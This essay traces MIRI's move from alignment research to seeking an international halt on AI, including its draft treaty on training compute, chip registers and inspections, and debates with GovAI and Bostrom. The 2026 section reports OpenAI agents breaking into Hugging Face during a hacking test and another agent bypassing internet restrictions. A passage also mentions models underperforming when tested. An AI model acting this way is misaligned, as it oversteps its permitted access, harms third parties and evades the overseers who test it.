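The article was TIME's most-visited page for a week, and someone raised it at a White House press briefing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February Yudkowsky had described the heads of the major laboratories as openly contemptuous of the issue. The statement is good evidence that some of them took the danger seriously, or at least wanted to say so, but it did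 not commit them to any action.

MIRI was changing its leadership at the same time. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer and longest-serving employee after Yudkowsky, began a trial as chief executive in February and officially took the post in June. The trial began before the TIME article appeared, so the article's reception can't have prompted it. Soares became president. According to MIRI, he had long focused on research and high-level strategy while Bourgon handled much of the daily work. MIRI (2023) announced the changes in October and added that technical research was no longer its top priority.

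Late in 2023 Bourgon took part in one of the United States Senate's AI Insight Forums, meetings between senators and outside experts. His *Written statement* (2023), dated 29 November, introduced MIRI as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI's past technical work was still a useful credential, though the organisation had begun to prioritise other work. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the meeting by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was, while other senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

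### The two beliefs that changed

Bourgon set out MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to make an international halt more likely, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research. It expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, and saw communications mainly as support for policy.

MIRI said it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its success in reaching the public had made it more hopeful about politics.

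MIRI lost hope in technical research partly because it came to expect AGI sooner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. If the median was right and safety would take 30 years, alignment researchers would finish about two decades too late. The two figures are guesses by different people, but they show how MIRI could lose hope in technical research without changing its mind about how hard alignment is.

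MIRI had become more optimistic about the political alternative, but it did not say that alignment had turned out to be easier. It thought researchers, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties.

MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI had given alignment research a 4 per cent chance of succeeding in time and a halt a 1 per cent chance. If the first figure fell to 2 per cent and the second rose to 3, the halt would become more likely to succeed than alignment research, although it would still probably fail. Neither change would be enough alone. MIRI published no such figures, and its choice also depended on how much its own work could improve each chance.

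In the discussion below the update, a MIRI staff member said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected someone to solve alignment in time. If people could easily direct a powerful AI to particular tasks, such as building nanotechnology, this person would rather use one to stop everybody else from building a dangerous system, which is the pivotal act MIRI had previously planned around. The belief that alignment is very hard had been a reason to start technical research early while MIRI thought there was still time, and it became a reason to seek a halt once MIRI thought time was running out.

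The new strategy also reversed the usual claim that governance has to wait for alignment. MIRI had become more doubtful that technical work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time.

MIRI had weaker evidence for its political hope. Magazine readers, senators and prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shown they were willing to discuss extinction. This weakened one of MIRI's earlier reasons for pessimism, that important people dismissed the danger. But it didn't show that states would enforce a ban against one another, or that a company would stop while a rival was close behind.

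MIRI thought public opinion would have to shift further before governments did enough. It also saw value in preparing laws and precedents that governments could use if a major disaster later alarmed them. In 2022 Soares had doubted that an early disaster would change much. Preparation partly answers that doubt, since officials would at least have a plan to follow.

### What people would do with the time

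Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should use a halt to find ways to make humans more intelligent, for example by emulating human brains on computers, rather than simply to do more alignment research. Those smarter people could then work on alignment. MIRI added the practical argument that regulators may find it hard to tell when AI has become safe enough for development to resume, whereas enhancing people is much less risky and it is easier to tell whether it has worked.

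Commenters disagreed about how long biological enhancement would take. One expected it to take decades or generations, because parents would have to select embryos repeatedly. Another claimed that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even then, the children would need about twenty years to grow up and train as researchers. An agreement that depended on them would have to outlast several governments in every major country.

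MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent. It wrote that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, because a safe one could do so much good.

### The off switch

MIRI asked governments that were not ready for a halt to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI (2024) wrote in its May communications strategy that this would require advance planning by laboratories and governments, international controls on computing power, and a fast procedure for using them.

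If a government learned that a company was training a dangerous system, stopping the work everywhere could take years without preparation. It might take only days if the government already knew where the chips were, had a law that let it intervene and had an agreement with other countries. An official who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still support such an off switch as insurance. GovAI's research on compute governance would also help to build one, since governments could use an international register of AI chips to identify which data centres to close.

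But an off switch helps only if someone uses it in time. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. MIRI also believed that nobody could demonstrate the capabilities that worried it most before it was too late. If so, governments would have to act without conclusive evidence, and having an off switch would not make that decision much easier. A government with a purely national switch could also stop only its own companies, while foreign ones continued.

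### Disagreement about research

In 2024 MIRI founded a Technical Governance Team to work on the technical questions that regulation and treaties raise. MIRI continued some alignment research, though much less than before. It planned to hire more technical governance researchers and a few more people for communications the following year (MIRI, 2024).

Under the new strategy, MIRI projected spending $5.6 million in 2024, within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million it had spent each year from 2019 to 2023. According to MIRI, its communications team had two people at the start of 2024: Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the communications work alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager.

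Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, published her disagreement in a footnote to the January update. She accepted that MIRI could help push for effective regulation in the short term, but thought its comparative advantage after that lay more in research. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for empirical research and to work on safety standards, including how regulators could measure whether an AI system was safe. She thought scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the laboratories needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing laboratories and building academic agreement than by hoping for substantial regulation.

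Thiergart's plan resembles GovAI's work on testing and standards more than MIRI's earlier mathematical research. The Technical Governance Team gave her part of what she asked for, but MIRI kept its public campaign. Whether her plan is better than the campaign depends largely on how much safety standards can achieve. If developers can make AI reasonably safe by building it to pass better tests, her plan could prevent a disaster within a few years. If no existing method can align a superintelligence, a good test would mainly show that nobody should build one, and governments would still have to stop anyone from trying.

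One commenter thought MIRI had given up on technical progress too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades searching for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, because they assumed that some things were absolutely at rest. Einstein dropped that assumption and made rapid progress. The commenter thought a few more people with unusual ideas could solve alignment, or at least make it much less confusing, within ten years.

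The small number of attempts is a good reason not to treat alignment as impossible. The comparison with Einstein is weaker because it starts with a famous success, and because physicists could test his theory without risking everyone's lives. Yudkowsky had made the first objection to people who cited successful political movements. Still, ten years is close to the median in MIRI's poll, so someone who shared the commenter's optimism would have reason to keep funding new approaches.

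Another commenter complained that MIRI had discouraged young people who might have solved the problem. Someone replied that the announcement was indeed demoralising, but that people should do what they think works, and shouldn't pretend to believe in a plan in order to keep others working on it.

### Blunt advocacy and expert advice

MIRI's communications strategy was unusually direct. Its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Duleba, who wrote the strategy, reported that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, build credibility and stay within the range of views that politicians consider respectable. MIRI rejected this advice for three reasons.

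First, many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach. Duleba claimed that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker version of its view in public. She named nobody, so outsiders can't check how common this is. Second, she thought audiences were tired of ordinary political language and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, and most important in her view, politicians would never take such drastic measures unless they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. She feared that normal bargaining would turn any law into an ineffective compromise.

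MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, but also their advisers, particularly those with national security experience. It hoped that public demand would make elected politicians more willing to act. It continued to talk to technical experts because they were best able to find mistakes in its arguments. MIRI left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities to other groups. It also wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky. Its planned projects included a new website and a short book for general readers.

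GovAI also wanted to influence governments, but it mostly did so by giving officials detailed advice.

| | MIRI in 2024 | GovAI in 2023 and 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main request | A worldwide halt, or at least an off switch | Testing, safety standards and oversight, with stricter measures if the risks justify them |
| How it tried to persuade | Public argument and plain warnings | Research, memos, and staff in government |
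| What it risked | Officials might dismiss or stop inviting it | Proposals might be too weak, or too close to what companies prefer |

The two approaches suit different beliefs about how much partial measures help. A compromise that secures a four-month delay is valuable if developers need six months to test a system properly. But if alignment will take 30 years, an organisation that softens its demands to get four months gains almost nothing. People who think alignment is harder need to ask more of governments, as Dafoe's 2018 agenda had implied.

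The approaches can also help each other. MIRI said it was useful for its proposals to be part of the debate even if they weren't popular. An official who has heard a demand to close every large data centre may see a licensing law as moderate. If MIRI ever persuades governments to stop AI development, those governments will need people who know how to count chips and inspect data centres. But a badly received campaign could damage everyone who asks for caution.

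### MIRI's credibility

One person in the discussion of the January update worried that MIRI could lose its audience by concentrating on how hard alignment is. If researchers appeared to make progress over the next few years, politicians might conclude that MIRI had been wrong, whether or not the progress was real. MIRI would then struggle to persuade them of any other danger from AI.

Some people replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that the public should trust MIRI less if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI staff member added that its message didn't depend on proving that a solution was generations away. Policymakers could much more easily verify that nobody had solved alignment yet and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. This message is safer and is enough to justify caution, but politicians may want more than an unsolved problem before they agree to close an industry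 for decades.

A commenter who had argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011 suggested another argument for a pause. This person estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that failed alignment would lose most of the future's potential value and, if alignment succeeded, a chance of about 50 per cent that the value would be lost some other way, which makes a total risk of roughly 75 per cent. The second risk would remain even if alignment looked more likely to succeed, because people might not be wise enough to use a superintelligence's power. MIRI's staff member thought this message was dangerous because a government that feared what foreigners might do with a superintelligence could decide to build one first.

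Matthew Barnett, who had debated MIRI's views for years, objected to the forecast itself. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent unless the world paused. He thought AI would probably be very good for people alive now, so they would lose a great deal from a halt. He also complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and rarely led to predictions that people could check before the catastrophe.

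MIRI's defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish, a very strong chess program, without knowing which moves it will make. Barnett replied that chess has fixed rules and exactly one opponent who wants to win, and that MIRI had not shown that the world's relationship with AI would be similar. Another reader pointed out that scientists who predict the climate in 2100 also predict it for 2040 and 2070, and argued that a theory that predicts near-certain doom should also predict some signs along the way.

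Another critic said Yudkowsky had wrongly expected a small group to write a self-improving program, dismissed neural networks and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. If this is fair, his other forecasts deserve less trust. His new policy is also more practical, because governments can find a data centre full of GPUs much more easily than a few programmers.

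## 2024–2026: a treaty to halt AI and the alternatives to it

MIRI's Technical Governance Team worked on how governments would find those data centres and what they would do with them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how countries could check one another's claims under three example policies. Many of the ideal tools did not exist yet, such as chips that could securely report what their owners were using them for. But Scher and Thiergart argued that inspectors with access to a data centre could often substitute for these tools. If they are right, a treaty doesn't have to wait for better chips, but rival states would have to let each other's inspectors in, which is more intrusive than monitoring from a distance.

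Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Countries build an off switch and later agree to use it |
| US national project | The American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development everywhere |
| Light touch | Governments mostly leave companies alone, much as they did in 2025 |
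| Threat of sabotage | Countries slow one another's projects by sabotaging them or threatening to |

MIRI's 2025 report "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" argues that every scenario except the off switch, an internationally coordinated halt to AI development, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The national project scenario resembles the pivotal act that MIRI used to plan around, but with a government carrying it out instead of a small team. GovAI's proposals for licences and safety tests would fall somewhere between light-touch regulation and the off switch, since a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop one company without stopping the whole field.

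### The draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the off switch and halt into a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it soon, but acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

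The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Either country could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the treaty from day to day. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

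The case for the draft doesn't depend on MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues argued that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, an estimate many experts accept, is far higher than the risks societies tolerate from nuclear power and other industries. For this comparison they cited, among other sources, a study of risk thresholds by Leonie Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI. They also cited FHI's race model to explain why developers who fear a catastrophe keep racing.

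### Limits on training

The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nobody may carry it out |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
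| Under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Nobody may carry it out |

By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models, partly because many of their weights were public and no government could recall them. The separate limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

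Scher and colleagues called their numbers guesses. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limited training compute instead, and set the main limit well below the level they expected to be dangerous. That limit is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in President Biden's executive order, which only required developers to report.

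DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the limit. If a company with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips wanted to train a model that size, it would have to send its plans to the technical body, and the inspectors would refuse permission. If it started anyway, it would cross the limit after 11.7 days and finish after about 35. With 10,000 chips, the inspectors would have little more than a day to stop it before it crossed the limit. With 16 chips, the company would need two years to reach the limit and six to finish.

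### Finding the chips

This is why the treaty limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep larger clusters in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models.

Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters and register the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

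Scher and colleagues expected governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those over 1,000 within ten days, those over 100 within a hundred days, and the smallest within two years. Governments would therefore probably miss the treaty's 120-day deadline for small clusters, although most of the world's AI chips are in large ones.

A state could also request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. These inspections would be the treaty's strongest tool for finding hidden chips, but they would be least reliable in the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block any inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the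 draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries run their own checks with satellites and spies and by giving them everything the technical body learns.

### Limits on research

Because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training, the treaty would also ban or monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular tasks such as discovering drugs.

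Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential to frontier development. They pointed to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The precedent is useful because a halt would leave many AI researchers unemployed, and governments would want to know who hired them next.

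Research is harder to police than training because a large training run needs a building full of chips, while a few people with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues conceded that such small projects would be difficult to detect.

### States that refuse

States that joined the treaty could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision. States that stayed out would lose access to new chips and to the machines that make them. If a non-member pursued superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

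The treaty authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that took such action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the target state's government. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action.

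Scher and colleagues' proposal is more careful than Yudkowsky's in TIME, but it leaves the same danger of war with a country outside the treaty. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American airstrikes of 2025. Iran, like Iraq in 1981, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that such rules may not work. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

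### The case in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares had made the public case for such a treaty in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the book argues that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In the last chapters, they call for states to gather the most powerful chips into monitored sites and outlaw publishing research on more powerful AI methods. Since nobody knows how many chips are safe, they suggest letting people keep no more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. The draft treaty's limit is twice as high, although Scher and colleagues said they might have to lower it to eight.

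In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares are also more hopeful about politics than Yudkowsky was in early 2023, when he stressed how much harder AI was to control than nuclear weapons. They point out that many people expected a nuclear war after the Second World War, and that leaders who knew they would lose everything worked to prevent it. But those leaders were trying to avoid using weapons they already had and had seen destroy two cities, whereas a halt would require leaders to give up something valuable.

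### The same tools for conditional rules

Researchers connected with Oxford were developing many of the same tools. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*. Ben Harack and Robert Trager, who in 2023 had proposed certifying countries, were the first two of its 27 authors. Another was Aaron Scher of MIRI, who was first author of the draft treaty four months later. The treaty cites the Oxford report in its plans for locating and monitoring chips.

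In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues studied how to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips. The five co-authors include Brundage, formerly of FHI, and Heim, formerly of GovAI. From earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they identified six largely independent methods. Some use security features in the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and others rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If one method fails, another may still catch a violation.

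Their example of a rule to verify was that states would release a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security and judging them manageable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise suggests that agreements could set a minimum standard for risk evaluations and safeguards.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that the number of calculations used to train a model was a good way to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, but that it should not by itself determine what developers have to do.

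| Tool | In MIRI's treaty | Under a conditional rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training threshold | Marks what nobody may train | Marks what a developer has to assess |
| Chip register | Covers every cluster above 16 chips | Covers clusters large enough to train a frontier model |
| Inspectors | Check that nobody is training a large model | Check that the developer trained and tested its model as agreed |
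| Safety tests | Help officials decide whether to change the limits | Decide whether the developer may continue |

A halt is simpler to check than a conditional rule in one respect. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can fit slow cables that prevent training but still let finished models run. Under a conditional rule, large training runs are legal, so inspectors have to find out whether a particular run followed the rules. But a halt requires inspectors to find thousands of small clusters that they can ignore under a conditional rule.

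Other proposals would have countries build advanced AI together, such as the "CERN for AI" that Brundage described in December 2024. In the race model, merging projects reduces the pressure to skimp on safety. Scher and colleagues rejected this as an alternative to a halt because an international body wouldn't know how to align a superintelligence either. But they thought a globally monitored project could be one condition for ending a halt. They would also want alignment researchers to have several years of success and to agree that their methods worked.

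### Whether conditional rules stop in time

Most of GovAI's proposals would let a developer continue until an assessment finds a serious danger. Scher and colleagues thought this would be too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. If the model can do AI research, it may also find algorithms that make limits on chips useless. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres.

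Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep running existing models, because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. If later models can, a government that adopts the same text years later would also have to monitor how people use them. Such monitoring is much harder than checking for new training, and Scher and colleagues thought it might become impossible.

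Supporters of conditional rules could reply that regulators can leave a margin too, by making developers stop at the first signs of a dangerous ability. This works if abilities grow gradually and models don't perform below their ability when tested. A limit on training computation doesn't depend on either assumption, but it also blocks models that would have been harmless. A licensing system could combine the two approaches by banning large training runs unless the developer has permission.

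The burden of proof remains in dispute. Under coordinated pausing, developers stop only after someone finds a danger, whereas MIRI's treaty would ban building superintelligence until researchers show that it would be safe.

Some people expect AI to shorten the wait by doing much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues replied that the first AIs as capable as people might not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would have to trust these systems, or get useful work out of systems they didn't trust. Even if that could work, researchers couldn't use the systems if a halt had already stopped developers from building them. Whether to halt before or after AI becomes as capable as people therefore depends largely on how useful and how dangerous it would be at that level.

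### Secret projects and algorithmic progress

A state could sign the treaty and hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, were unsure about those with 1,000, and expected those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimated that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a government could have many unregistered chips to hide.

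The low limit on training would help other countries find a hidden cluster in time. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under two weeks, but it would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If dangerous AI takes that much computing, other countries would have three years to find the cluster through sales records, informants or electricity use.

Better algorithms reduce this margin. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train when the treaty began would take 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later. Anyone could then train it on 16 unmonitored chips in about a week. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60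 each year. The same hundredfold drop would then take less than 14 months.

The faster figure strengthens the case for acting early and restricting research, but it also makes the treaty look less durable, because the technical body would have to keep lowering its limits. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could block the change. Progress might slow during a halt, since some of it may come from copying methods and outputs from newer models. How much it would slow depends on whether the research ban works, and that ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

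### Who would hold the power

Dafoe had warned in 2018 that the surveillance and central control needed to prevent a catastrophe could lead to tyranny. The draft treaty would give two governments power over the world's most advanced chips, a say in what researchers may study, and a legal basis for attacking other countries. It has no end date, and both governments would have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could prolong the halt for its own reasons.

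Scher and colleagues accepted that governments could abuse these powers, and suggested narrow legal authority, openness and shared control as safeguards. They argued that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

That comparison is strongest for people who expect someone to build an obedient superintelligence soon, though MIRI itself thinks nobody knows how to build one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away would also see the treaty's powers as an immediate danger and the company's as a distant one. Conditional regulation gives governments some of the same powers, but it usually gives them to national regulators and applies to fewer people.

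### Bostrom's case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined what people would lose by waiting to build superintelligence. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because people already die of ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quoted Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

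Bostrom's models count only the interests of people who already exist. They allow for progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, and differences in the quality of life before and after superintelligence. He found that even a high chance of catastrophe was often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off people favoured moving sooner. Under many assumptions, the best plan was to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom would therefore pause at a stage that MIRI doesn't want developers to reach until alignment is solved.

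A much simpler calculation than his shows why the length of a halt matters. Suppose that everyone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, that a safe superintelligence would let people live so long that the years before it hardly count, and that a halt would remove all the risk of building it. If the risk of dying from a superintelligence built today is p, a person's chance of survival is 1 − p without a halt and 0.99<sup>n</sup> with a halt of n years. The halt is better for that person only if 0.99<sup>n</sup> is greater than 1 − p.

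| Risk of building it today | Longest halt worth accepting |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | about 10 years |
| 26% | about 30 years |
| 50% | about 69 years |
| 95% | about 298 years |

On these assumptions, the 10 per cent risk that Scher and colleagues treated as intolerable would justify a halt of about ten years, but not of several decades. At the level of risk MIRI's leaders believe in, even a century-long halt would be worthwhile if researchers used it to solve alignment. Someone who shared MIRI's view of the danger could therefore accept Bostrom's way of counting and still support MIRI's treaty.

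The result also changes if future generations count, as they did in Dafoe's 2017 talk, because even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could then justify a thirty-year delay. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had set this wider question aside for later work. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom added that he would not call the paper's moral standpoint correct or endorse it all things considered.

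In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, then 58, was one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper considers, and he thought the race put his chances of living to 65 at risk.

FHI's founder makes a clear case against long delay in the paper. The paper is weak evidence of what Oxford's governance researchers believe, because many of them had spent years looking for ways to give developers more time.

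### Public support and national interest

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans polled by FLI thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is evidence that the basic idea of a halt is popular, but the question did not mention enforcing one with foreign inspectors or airstrikes.

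*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that countries could choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Grace had argued similarly in 2022 that winning a race to build AI is worth little if the AI is likely to kill the winner. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the incentives in China, where Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

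Wu's plan shows that a major Chinese company wanted to compete, but not that the Chinese government would refuse an agreement, because American companies were also investing heavily before anyone had asked them to stop. MIRI collected Chinese officials' statements in a memo, updated in October 2026, and concluded that China had signalled its willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. That willingness does not establish that China would accept limits.

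### Politics in 2026

Events in 2026 gave governments and companies much more to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

After another agent bypassed internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). This resembles the first two steps of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, but under their scheme OpenAI's competitors would also have paused related work.

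Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, was now chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. In 2013 Amodei had predicted that researchers would take safety seriously once advanced AI looked close, and his essay is some evidence that he was right. Its proposals are closer to GovAI's work on audits and the advice about coordination drawn from the race model than to a treaty banning large training runs.

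On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. GovAI's researchers had also recommended audits, but Anderljung and colleagues had doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not limit training, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

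Four days earlier, the American government had announced regular talks with China about superintelligence, as well as a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The two countries planned to meet again by November.

This is the event most like MIRI's treaty, because the draft includes a possible path to a halt that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and secure lines of communication. The two countries would limit training and let inspectors in only later. But Trager, Dafoe and others at Oxford had also studied agreements between states, and governments have opened hotlines for many other dangers. A channel for incidents would also be useful to someone who wanted conditional rules rather than a halt.

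In Congress, MIRI supported the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a more modest measure than a ban. The bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government evaluate advanced AI systems before companies release them. MIRI called it an "exciting step" towards preventing a catastrophe. The bill is close to what GovAI's researchers had proposed in 2023. An organisation that wants a halt can still support it because it would give officials experience with dangerous models and some power over the companies that build them.

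MIRI and GovAI had both argued for years that governments should prepare, but none of this shows that either caused the accord, the dialogue or Amodei's essay. The companies also had to respond to break-ins by their own agents. MIRI's staff were, however, reaching larger audiences. In 2026 Soares appeared with Helen Toner at a meeting of chief executives, and Bourgon discussed advanced AI on Fox News, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

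The Technical Governance Team kept working on the treaty's weak points. It had six papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, and MIRI published studies of training spread across hidden sites and of cables too slow for training. The team also began to train newcomers, as GovAI had done for years. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, offered fellows $1,200 a week for an eight-week programme, starting with a week in Berkeley.
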